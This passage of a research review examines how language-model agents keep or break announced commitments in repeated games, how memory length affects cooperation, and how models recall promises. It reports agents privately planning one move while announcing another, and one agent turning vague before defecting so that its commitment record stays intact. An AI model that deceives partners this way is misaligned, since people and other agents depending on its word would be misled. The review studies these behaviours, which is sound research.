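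Shi and colleagues say that an agent breaks a commitment when its move differs from its announcement. The premeditation rate measures how many of these breaks the agent had planned:

premeditation rate = breaks in which the announcement already differed from the plan ÷ all breaks

One round of the restaurant game shows how this works. The cheap dish is worth 5 to a diner and costs 2, while the expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. Switching to the expensive dish brings 5 more in enjoyment and adds only 1.2 to the diner's share of the bill, so each diner gains 3.8 by switching, whatever the others do. Yet everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one. Suppose that all five agents announce "cheap":

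| Agent | Private plan | Announcement | Order | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Fully honest |
| 2 | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Fully honest |
| 3 | Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Premeditated deception |
| 4 | Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Impulsive deviation |
| 5 | Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Planned to deceive, but kept to the announcement |

Agents 3 and 4 broke their commitments and earned 5.6 each, while the others earned 0.6. Of the two, only agent 3 had planned to do so, so the premeditation rate for this round is 50%.

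In the games with six options, an agent's move can differ from both its plan and its announcement. Shi and colleagues write that they don't count such a break as premeditated, but their formula does, so the premeditation rates for those games are a little uncertain.

### How much the game matters

When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke their commitments at these rates. The figures in brackets are premeditation rates, calculated from the published breakdown of each model's behaviour:

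| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Fishing | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteering | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Tokens | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Effort | 15.3% (76%) | 0.0% | 25.0% (75%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 never broke a commitment in the effort game but broke 61.9% of them in the volunteering game. GPT-5.2 and Llama varied even more. (According to the abstract, the same model ranges from perfect honesty to near-total deviation, but that range combines Claude's lowest rate with Llama's highest.) A model's record in one game is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another, even if the games look similar. For example, GPT-5.2 kept most of its announcements in the token game and almost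 none in the restaurant game, although a selfish player would defect in both.

Overall, the agents had planned about 79% of the breaks. Planned breaks were a minority in four of the 17 combinations that had any breaks, most clearly when GPT-5.2 played the volunteering game. There it usually planned and announced the same move, then made a different one. "Impulsive" may be the wrong word for these breaks, because agents hear the other announcements after making their own and before acting, and a selfish agent no longer needs to volunteer if another has offered to. Cicero's honest messages could similarly become broken promises when a later offer changed its plan.

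An agent can have a high break rate without exploiting anyone. In the restaurant game, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 per round on average, almost the most that all five can earn together. In the bar game, they almost always earned nothing, which means they announced they would go out and then all stayed home. GPT-5.2 broke its commitments in the restaurant game about as often as Llama did, but it announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Only GPT-5.2's announcements resemble broken promises in the ordinary sense, because nobody relies on another diner to order an expensive dish.

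### Honesty over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues found four patterns over time, and these are the clearest examples of each:

| Pattern | Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily high | GPT-5.2, restaurant | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| Steadily high | Llama-4-Maverick, bar | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Quick fall | Claude Opus 4.6, restaurant | 100% | 6% | 21% |
| Quick fall | Claude Opus 4.6, tokens | 100% | 17% | 8% |
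| Quick fall | GPT-5.2, tokens | 97% | 62% | 5% |
| Gradual fall | Llama-4-Maverick, effort | 72% | 52% | 10% |
| Gradual fall | Claude Opus 4.6, fishing | 95% | 76% | 41% |
| Rise | GPT-5.2, volunteering | 10% | 19% | 33% |

Broken commitments can become less common because agents start to do what they said, or because they start to admit what they were going to do anyway. In the token game, payoffs distinguish the two cases, since the average payoff is 5 plus half of the average contribution. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 in the first round to 6.07 in the last, so its agents went from contributing nothing to contributing about two of their five tokens. GPT-5.2's ended at 5.03, so its agents were contributing almost nothing, and they had stopped claiming otherwise. In the restaurant game, Claude's agents likewise became more honest without becoming more cooperative, and ordered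 the expensive dish throughout.

Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 learned to take advantage of volunteers as the volunteering game went on. If so, this hurt the agents, because all five ran on the same model and nobody volunteered when too many of them held back. Their average payoff fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last. Llama-4-Maverick also became less reliable in this game after a sharp improvement. Its break rate rose from 41% in the second round to 70% in the last.

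The trust scores mostly followed the agents' honesty. Claude's average trust in the other players of the token game rose from 1.00 to 4.19. In the restaurant game, GPT-5.2 agents gave one another scores barely above 1 throughout, but they kept falsely announcing cheap dishes. It isn't clear why, since these announcements could hardly deceive anyone after the first few rounds.

None of these trends shows whether agents keep older promises, because each announcement is made just before the move it concerns. An agent's notes from earlier rounds describe the other players but not its own statements, so a promise it made in round 1 about round 10 would be lost unless it happened to plan the same move again. A model whose break rate falls from 72% to 10% has become more honest about its next move, but it might still abandon a pact made at the start. People's behaviour can also change over a session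 when every promise is new, as it did among Vanberg's participants.

The design could test old promises if agents announced in round 1 what they will do in, say, round 6, and received the earlier announcements in full when they act. Comparing how often agents keep these announcements with how often they keep ones made in round 6 would show whether age matters. The existing agents carry only short notes, so their behaviour also can't show how a long record of past play affects cooperation. The Memory Curse experiments are better suited to that question because they vary how many past rounds a model sees.

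### Groups of different models

An honest agent may do badly if others read its announcements differently. To study this, Shi and colleagues placed one or two agents running on one model in a group running on another. The largest losses occurred in the restaurant game:

| Lone agent and the other four | Lone agent's payoff, announcing first | The others' payoff | Lone agent's payoff, announcing last |
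|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.23 |
| Llama with Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | −0.10 |
| Claude with GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps for Llama appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Llama did worse when it heard the other agents' announcements before making its own.

Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding. On this account, Llama orders the cheap dish because the others say they will too, but they then order the expensive one. This fits GPT-5.2's results in those groups, where 79% of its announcements were deceptive when Llama announced first.

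The figures for Claude don't fit. Claude's announcements were deceptive only 14% of the time in the corresponding groups, where Llama did even worse. The payoffs imply that the four Claude agents ordered the expensive dish in practically every round, so they must usually have said that they would. Llama still ordered the cheap dish about half of the time. (In any round, a diner with the expensive dish earns 5 more than one with the cheap dish, and each expensive order lowers the group's total by 1, so the average payoffs reveal how often each side ordered what.)

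A simpler explanation is that Llama often orders the cheap dish regardless of what anyone announces. It almost always did so in groups made up only of copies of itself. Its predecessor, Llama-3.3-70B, behaved similarly in the one-shot games, where it switched to the cheap dish every time Shi and colleagues had assigned it the announcement "expensive". If this is right, Llama loses because it cooperates with players who openly refuse to cooperate, and a shared understanding of announcements wouldn't protect it.

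The result also depends on how many agents of each model are in the group. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents 1.53. These payoffs would mean that GPT-5.2 ordered the cheap dish in about nine rounds out of ten, although it almost never did so when the group had only one Llama agent. Shi and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and it could be an error in the table.

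A gap in payoffs can also arise without one side exploiting the other. The widest gap occurred in the bar game, where a lone Claude agent earned 8.55 per round by going to the bar that the four Llama agents had left empty. The Llama agents earned 0.04, but they lost nothing to Claude, since they had also stayed at home and earned about zero when they played among themselves.

Claude and GPT-5.2 agents learned to announce their moves truthfully in at least some mixed groups. Shi and colleagues report that both models began the restaurant game by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time, but by the fourth round both openly announced the expensive dish. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but their payoffs did not increase. The change can't have been this quick in every group, because with one Claude agent among four GPT-5.2 agents, GPT-5.2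 was deceptive in 66% of all rounds when Claude announced first. That rate would be impossible if GPT-5.2 had stopped deceiving after the third round.

### Planned, but not described as a broken promise

The two studies seem to conflict on whether models knowingly break their promises. Shi and colleagues conclude that most promise-breaking in the one-shot games occurs without any awareness in the models' written reasoning, but that most of it in the repeated games is planned.

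The evidence for the first conclusion comes from an LLM judge, GPT-5.1, which read the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations and scored each from 1 to 5. About half scored 1, meaning the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. Another 16% scored 4 or 5, which required words such as "lie" or "break promise", or some strategic reasoning about announcements. The rest mentioned the announcement without comment or described the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering".

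The models differed widely. When GPT-5-mini deviated from its announced move, it didn't mention the announcement 83% of the time, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B. Scores of 1 and 2 together made up a majority for only four of the nine models. The claim that most models lack awareness therefore depends on counting neutral descriptions as unaware too, even though a model that writes that it is changing its mind has clearly noticed that its move differs from its announcement.

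The premeditation rate instead comes from comparing two answers in the agent's private plan, one about its intended move and one about its announcement. An agent that answers "expensive" for the move and "cheap" for the announcement counts as having planned a deception, even if it never describes the announcement as a promise. If it then explains its order by writing that the expensive dish earns 3.8 more whatever the others do, a judge who saw only that explanation would give it a 1, although the deviation was premeditated.

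The instructions also make a difference. In the repeated games, each agent must state separately what it will do and what it will say, and is told that nobody else will see the plan. A model may infer from this that the two answers could differ. The agent then sees its plan again when it makes its announcement and when it chooses its move, which makes a planned deception easy to carry out. In the one-shot games, the researchers had already made the announcement, so the model could not plan a false one. The two studies also have no models in common. Researchers could check whether the instructions have this effect by applying the five-point scale to the plans and explanations from the repeated games.

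The agents' written plans are better evidence than their reasoning of whether they broke their word knowingly or forgot it. An agent that writes a plan to announce one move and make another has probably broken its word knowingly, although a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. Reasoning that omits the announcement is very weak evidence that the agent forgot it, because the announcement was in the same short prompt and the researchers had asked only for brief reasoning. In one published example, the reasoning argues for keeping to the announcement, but the recorded move breaks it. The recorded move was the most common of five answers, so the reasoning may come from an answer that chose a different move.

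### Messages that make play steadier

Announcements can make agents more predictable without making them more honest. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for ten rounds. In half of the games, each agent sent its partner one sentence before every move. They measured how often agents switched between their two options from one round to the next.

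Agents switched moves 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Across 96 combinations of model, game and background story, messages made play significantly steadier in 71 and less steady in five. In all five, the background story described the game as a social or team situation.

Two of the four models account for most of this effect. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B switched 94.4% of the time and Granite 3.3 8B 91.7%. An agent that picked at random would switch at most half of the time on average, so these two had a strong tendency to alternate. Messages reduced switching by 83.2 percentage points in Qwen and 73.5 in Granite, but by only 14.5 in Gemma 2 9B and 8.3 in Falcon 3 7B. Larger models may not have this tendency, in which case messages would reduce their switching less.

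The content of the messages explains only part of the effect. Lorè and colleagues replayed Qwen's decisions with different text in place of the partner's latest message. The real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. But when the unrelated text was formatted as a partner's message, expected switching rose by 8.2 points, so Qwen responded to what its partner seemed to be saying.

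Lorè and colleagues measured whether agents repeated their moves, not whether their messages were true. An agent that announces cooperation but defects in all ten rounds repeats its move every time, even though its announcements are all false. Messages did increase how often both players cooperated, by 26 to 30 points depending on the game. An agent that tends to repeat its last move might also keep an old agreement that has dropped out of its notes, but nobody seems to have tested this.

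### Promises that cover several rounds

Unlike the work of Tewolde and colleagues, *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents do what they say as well as whether they cooperate. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 50 people in 24 games, many of them repeated. Players can write freely to one another, so their promises can cover more than one round. An LLM judge sorts each message into one of 15 categories, such as promises, threats and reassurance. The benchmark then scores how well an agent's actions match its stated intentions, and how well they match its commitments in particular.

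In a sample report on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent scored 55 out of 100 for keeping its commitments. In round 9 it promised to keep cooperating to the end, but it defected one round later, knowing that round 10 was the last.

Another game shows an agent avoiding a clear promise before it defects. Kimi-K2-Thinking, playing against GPT-5.1, cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. The judge rated how firmly it committed itself, how self-interested its private reasoning was and how cooperative it sounded:

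| Rounds | Strength of commitment | Self-interest in reasoning | Cooperative tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 79 | 34 | 91 |
| 4–9 | 55 | 63 | 86 |
| 10 | 22 | 94 | 61 |

Kimi still sounded friendly mid-game, but it was already committing to less. This is only one game, and a language model produced the ratings, but the result suggests a weakness in follow-through rates that count only explicit promises, because an agent can protect its record by becoming vague before it defects. It also suggests that a partner should pay attention when an ally stops repeating a promise.

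Xie and colleagues report that people were more consistent than the models, but their measure compares an agent's overall grades for behaviour, reasoning and communication, so it doesn't show whether people kept more promises. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people scored 86, 82 and 89, while GPT-5 pro scored 94, 96 and 79. An agent that scored 40 on all three would count as perfectly consistent, however many promises it had broken.

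Researchers could learn more about old promises from the benchmark's records than from its scores. The records include every message and move in each round, so researchers could compare agents that promised early in a game to cooperate until the end with agents that first made that promise in round 9. Agents that promise early may differ in other ways, so a cleaner experiment would randomly assign when the promise is made.

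## How a longer record of past play changes cooperation

An agent that plays many rounds with the same partner can build up a long record of past moves, including every time the partner failed to cooperate. In *The Memory Curse* (May 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues varied how much of this record agents could see and found that a longer record often led to less cooperation. The agents exchanged no messages and made no promises, so the results are about willingness to cooperate, not whether agents keep old agreements.

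### Seven models and four games

Liu and colleagues had copies of the same model play one another for up to 500 rounds. They tested seven open-weight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B. These came out between 2023 and 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each model played four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 200 each if both cooperate and 100 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 300.
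- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and pays out equally to all three.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
- In the trust game, both players get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. One of them can get 20 by defecting on a cooperating partner, who gets nothing.

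Before each move, the agent saw the moves and payoffs from the most recent rounds. The number of rounds shown, called the history length, ranged from 0 to 80. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 99% and included an instruction to maximise long-run payoff. An agreement to cooperate in this prisoner's dilemma needs only a 50% chance of another round, so the folk theorem easily allows cooperation at 99%. A player can sustain cooperation by copying its partner's last move, which requires one round of history.

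Between history lengths of 2 and 80, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The drops ranged from 3 to 85 percentage points, with a median of 39. Liu and colleagues class the other ten as staying at 95% or more, although one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, dips to 90.2% at ten rounds. These are some of the cooperation rates, in percent:

| Model and game | 0 rounds shown | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
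|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B, trust | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92.1% to 20.6% as it saw more past rounds. Most of that drop came between three rounds of history, when it cooperated 84.9% of the time, and five, when it cooperated 36.2% of the time. The model was an exception in this game. Five of the other six almost always cooperated at every history length from 1 to 80, and Mistral-7B's rate fell only to 85.3%. In the other three games, cooperation fell in 16 of 21 cases.

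### How one defection can spread

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a defection stays in the record of past play and provokes more defections. Models choose their moves with some randomness, so even a mostly cooperative agent defects occasionally. With a history length of 2 rounds, that defection drops out of the record after two rounds. With a length of 80, the partner sees it for 80 rounds and may retaliate in any of them, and each retaliation then stays in the record for another 80.

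This could create a tipping point. Suppose a visible defection has a 2% chance of provoking another in each round. With two rounds in view, each defection provokes 0.04 more on average, and defections die out. With 80 rounds in view, each provokes 1.6 more, so defections multiply and cooperation collapses. The tipping point is 50 rounds, where each defection provokes one more on average. For a model with a 25% chance of retaliating, the tipping point would be four rounds, about where GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation broke down.

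GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning in the public goods game fits this account. With two rounds in view, its reasoning was that contributing would encourage the others. With 20, the plan was to contribute only after both opponents had done so together. All three players ran on the same model, so if each followed this rule, none would contribute first. With 80, its reasoning in round 500 only repeated the last line of the record, which showed that all three had defected, and it defected again.

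Runs with the same set-up could also end very differently. With a record of 40 past rounds, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 34.2% of its moves in the traveler's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 46.6 percentage points across three runs. One run of near-total cooperation and two of near-total defection would give about these figures.

The ten stable cases are weaker evidence of resilience than they seem. In eight of them, agents with 80 rounds in view cooperated in 100.0% of their moves, so they had almost no defections to react to. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the public goods game is a better example, because its agents defected about 2% of the time and cooperation still held.

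Liu and colleagues ran five tests of the cause, but none introduced a single defection and followed its effects. *From Apology to Action* (2026) has a design better suited to that. It fixes the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma round, for example that only one player defected, then studies whether the agents apologise, offer compensation and cooperate afterwards.

### Reasoning about the past and the future

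In one of the five tests, Liu and colleagues counted words in the agents' written reasoning. They compared forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "mutual benefit", with terms they associate with caution or dwelling on the past, such as "betray" and "pattern". When agents could see 80 past rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the matched words in the ten stable cases and 34% in the other 18. In a separate count, GPT-OSS-20B used 57% fewer cooperative words and slightly fewer defensive words at a history length of 80 than at 2. Its reasoning seems to have become less cooperative without becoming more suspicious.

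The counts don't show what caused what, because an agent that is about to defect has little reason to write about mutual benefit. They are also crude, since "We have consistently cooperated" would count as dwelling on the past because the list includes "consistently".

To test for causation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. When the model could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma. The researchers selected examples by their reasoning, not by the move that followed, but 98% of the traces that passed their filter for this style ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have simply learned to cooperate.

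The fine-tuned model probably learned more than to answer "A0". In the published rules, A0 is the cooperative move in every game except the traveler's dilemma, where it is the least cooperative claim and A3 is the most. A model that had only learned to answer "A0" would have done worse in that game, but the fine-tuned model did better. But in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, it cooperated at least 99.9% of the time at every history length from 2 to 80, as an unconditional cooperator would. Its cooperation was less stable in the traveler's dilemma, where rates ranged from 71.0% to 98.2% and some runs collapsed into defection. Playing the model against a persistent defector would show whether it had learned to look ahead or to ignore the record of past play.

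In another test, the agents were told to give their move without any reasoning. With 80 rounds in view, this raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 cases, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in seven. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse. They highlight Llama-3.3-70B, which cooperated in the trust game 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. That example comes from a list that gives, for each model, the game in which reasoning did the most harm. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Gemma-3-12B in the public goods game, where the model cooperated 53.0% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

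Reasoning also can't explain why GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma. Without reasoning, cooperation fell from 96.8% to 25.3%, the same 71.5-point drop as with reasoning. However, OpenAI trained this model to reason before it answers, so the instruction not to reason may not have stopped it. Where removing reasoning did produce steady cooperation, the agents may have been repeating a fixed move. For example, without reasoning and with 80 rounds in view, Gemma-3-12B always cooperated in two of the games and almost never in the other two.

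### Length and content

A longer history gives the model more text to process, and it usually also contains more defections. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in view in the trust game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The last row of the table gives the results from the main experiment for agents that saw only two rounds:

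| History shown | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-4-Scout | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 real rounds | 9.5% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 34.8% |
| 40 invented, 40 real | 10.6% | 13.5% | 31.6% | 11.6% | 28.5% |
| 70 invented, 10 real | 46.0% | 26.4% | 65.8% | 70.8% | 32.7% |
| 78 invented, 2 real | 84.0% | 36.3% | 97.4% | 87.9% | 45.4% |
| 2 real rounds only | 51.2% | 28.7% | 50.8% | 45.0% | 37.8% |

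In the strongest of the five tests, all five models cooperated more when they saw 78 invented peaceful rounds and two real ones than when they saw the two real rounds alone. The invented rounds would not have helped if the amount of text were the problem, so a long record can support cooperation if the rounds in it are peaceful. The test doesn't rule out a smaller effect of length, and a partner that keeps defecting can exploit an agent that sees invented peaceful rounds.

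In the traveler's dilemma, the researchers also tried an invented history that mixed full cooperation with full defection. With two real rounds left, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1% of the time after the mixed history and 41.8% after the purely cooperative one. The difference was much smaller for Gemma-3-12B, which cooperated 94.5% and 99.0% of the time, respectively.

### When one player sees more than the other

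Liu and colleagues also paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the longer history cooperated less in all five models they tested, by 10 to 28 points. However, in the published figures, player 1 always has the short history and player 2 the long one. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the game, which Liu and colleagues adapted, only player 2 can double its payoff by defecting, so the difference in roles may explain part of the gap.

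The public goods game avoids this problem because all three players have the same payoffs. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short history played two with long histories, the short-history agent cooperated 37.7% of the time and the long-history agents 5.0%. The gap was also large for Mistral-7B (70.6% and 48.8%), but small for Gemma-3-12B and close to zero for the two Llama models.

Agents with long histories didn't always reduce the group's cooperation. In GPT-OSS-20B groups, overall cooperation fell from 47.4% to 28.2% when one of the three players had a long history, and to 15.9% when two did. In Llama-4-Scout groups, it rose from 82.6% to 88.7% with one such player and 90.1% with two, and fell to 45.8% only when all three had long histories.

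### Other models and contrary results

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with frontier models or histories of comparable length. The closest check, by Tewolde and colleagues, used models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In a prisoner's dilemma that paid 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, average payoffs were 1.85, 1.77 and 1.85 when agents saw the last two, three and four rounds. When partners changed every round and agents saw one another's records, payoffs were somewhat higher with two rounds than with three or four. These windows are too short to test the effect, since GPT-OSS-20B's sharp fall came between three and five rounds. The two teams also share members, so the check isn't fully independent.

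A longer record can also make a model too forgiving. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 kept defecting when it saw only the last ten rounds, but went back to cooperating when it saw the whole history. The length of the record made no difference to the other two models. Because the opponent was a fixed program, Llama 2's moves could not provoke the escalating retaliation that may arise between two copies of a model. These studies show that a longer record can worsen a model's behaviour by making it either too hostile or too trusting.

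*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that GPT-4o often cooperated less in the last round of a repeated game than in a one-shot game when at least one player had a selfish personality. The longer history could have caused this, but so could the incentive to defect in the last round. Comparing repeated games with one-shot games is therefore not enough to show how a longer history affects cooperation.

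### Summaries and full transcripts

Agents in long games often work from a summary of past play, which could help or hurt cooperation. The summary might leave out an isolated defection and so prevent retaliation. But it might also reduce a mixed record to "Blue can't be trusted", leaving the agent no details with which to question that judgment.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma the history of play as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference in cooperation between formats was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2. It was 13.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not statistically significant, and smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Rewording the description of the agent's character reduced GPT-5.2's cooperation much more, from 98.2% to 23.0%. The summary statistics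 were added to the full history, so the experiment did not test replacing the history with a summary.

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, studied agents that carried only a running summary from one game to the next. Four agents had to assemble a password. Each knew one part and could pay a coin to check a teammate's part. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth was a script. When the script never failed, Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game without memory between games and 1.3 with the summary. GPT-5.1's checks fell from 2.8 to 0.4. A good record made the agents more trusting, as it did with Liu and colleagues' invented histories.

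The timing of failures also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its later checks at the scripted teammate when that teammate had failed in games 1 and 2, but 24% when the failures were in games 1 and 5, even though the second failure was then more recent. Chen suggests that the summary turns two failures in a row into a firm judgment that the teammate is unreliable. That is plausible, but no agents in the experiment read full transcripts, so the same pattern might have appeared without summaries.

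### Forgiveness after a breach

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 always defected after another player had defected once. The newer models Chen tested were less extreme. After a single failure in the first game, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.1 checks per game and GPT-5.1 averaged 1.2. Both checked more than they did with a perfect teammate but less than they did without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 2.8 checks, about as many as without memory.

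The evidence is less clear on whether a good record protects a partner that later fails. By games 9 to 11, Claude Opus 4.6 aimed 39% of its checks at a teammate that had failed in games 4 and 5, and 55% at one that had failed in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the reverse. GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at the teammate with the later failures and 82% at the one with the earlier failures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 43% and 21%. The later failures were also more recent, which may explain the results for those two models. The scripted teammate gave wrong answers but broke no promise, and people often judge a mistake less harshly than a betrayal.

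Messages can make it easier to restore cooperation. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), one type of agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection with a probability of 0.09 when players couldn't communicate and 0.22 when they could. Random errors sometimes changed a player's move in these games, and an honest message about the next move helped a partner recognise when a defection was accidental. Another type of agent practically always defected, with or without messages.

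### What a long record might do to a pact

If these results carry over to strategy games, the age of a pact should matter less than what has happened since the players made it. After ten peaceful turns, Yellow would have more reason to trust Blue than it did at the start. If Blue attacked in turn 5, the attack might still provoke Yellow in turn 15, even if the two had made peace in between.

Strategy games differ from these experiments in ways that could change the result. In a strategy game, an attack on the right turn can win the whole game, but the payoffs in Liu and colleagues' games are the same in every round. Their agents also had no agreed terms to return to after a defection. A pact might help players restore peace by making clear what each owes the other, or it might make a defection look worse because it also breaks a promise.

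Shortening the history would be a risky remedy. An agent that sees only the last two turns can't retaliate for a move in turn 5, but it also can't see a pact made in turn 3. Designers could instead keep the text of every agreement in view and shorten only the record of moves. To test whether a long record makes agents break a pact they can still read, researchers could have agents sign a pact in round 1, show them its terms in every round, stage one breach in some of the games, and vary how many past rounds the agents see.

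## Promises that are forgotten or could never be carried out

An agent can have access to a pact and still fail to think of it when making a decision. If somebody asks Yellow in turn 17 what it promised Blue, it only has to find the message from turn 3. When Yellow writes its orders, it has to notice without being asked that the attack it is considering would break an old promise. Psychologists call the first ability retrospective memory and the second prospective memory. Several teams tested language models for prospective memory in 2026, using errands, dialogues and stories instead of strategy games. Nobody benefits when the model forgets in these tests, so most failures can be attributed to lapses more easily than a broken pact in Diplomacy could.

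### Remembering when nobody asks

In *TriggerBench* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested both abilities on the same dialogues. In one, a user mentions early on that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi. After unrelated conversation, the user writes that they have arrived, and the assistant should remind them about the cello. In a copy of the dialogue, the researchers asked directly where the cello was.

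GPT-4o answered the direct questions correctly at least 98% of the time, even in dialogues of 100,000 tokens. But it gave unprompted warnings over 90% of the time when the dialogue contained little besides the fact and the trigger, and under 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. The warning rate of a large Qwen3 model that reasons before it answers fell from 96% to 44%.

A pact should be easier to remember than the cello, for two reasons. First, a promise is explicit, whereas the users in these dialogues never asked for a reminder. When the researchers added a request such as "give me a heads-up if I forget", GPT-4.1's success rate in scenarios like the one with the cello rose from 57% to 100% in short dialogues and from 31.5% to 81% at 40,000 tokens. Second, a plan to attack Blue and a pact with Blue both contain Blue's name. When the trigger repeated words from an earlier rule, the success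 rate was still around 90% at 100,000 tokens. However, a promise to help Blue "when things get tight in the south" may share no words with the position that should trigger it.

Zhang and colleagues measured distance in tokens, not turns. Games in O'Neill and colleagues' version of Risk are short enough that most pacts would probably fall at the shorter end of the range of distances tested. Long reasoning can also lower the success rate. When Qwen3 solved a competition maths problem between the fact and the trigger, its success rate fell from about 76% after solutions of some 3,000 tokens to about 40% after solutions of some 50,000.

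Competing work has a similar effect, and an agent that has to write orders for a whole army always has competing work. Adding another request to the user's final message cut GPT-4.1's success rate from 73% to 37%, but GPT-5.2's at high reasoning effort fell only from 98% to 92%.

GPT-5.2 had the opposite weakness. In dialogues where the user had already dealt with the problem, it correctly stayed silent only 44% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. In a strategy game, such an agent might keep honouring a pact after Blue had released it from its promise.

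The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 several kinds of memory in place of the full text:

| What GPT-4.1 worked from | Acted when it should | Stayed silent when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 55.0% | 76.8% |
| Search for similar passages | 48.4% | 62.6% |
| A-MEM | 37.0% | 56.4% |
| Mem0 | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| Letta-Sim | 64.6% | 54.7% |

A search based on "I've arrived" is unlikely to find a remark about a cello, and the results for the search and the first two memory systems reflect this weakness of retrieved notes. Letta-Sim also keeps a short list of important facts in the prompt at all times, which made GPT-4.1 act more often but also give more unnecessary warnings.

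### A simulated week of errands

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, had agents live through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any of its errands are due, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment once a slot opens. The menu of actions includes errands that aren't due yet and decoys. Some triggers appear only if the agent checks a clock, an inbox or another of 11 channels. The score, called F1, penalises both missed errands and unnecessary actions:

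F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If three errands are due and the agent performs two of them plus one that isn't due, it scores 4/6, or 67%.

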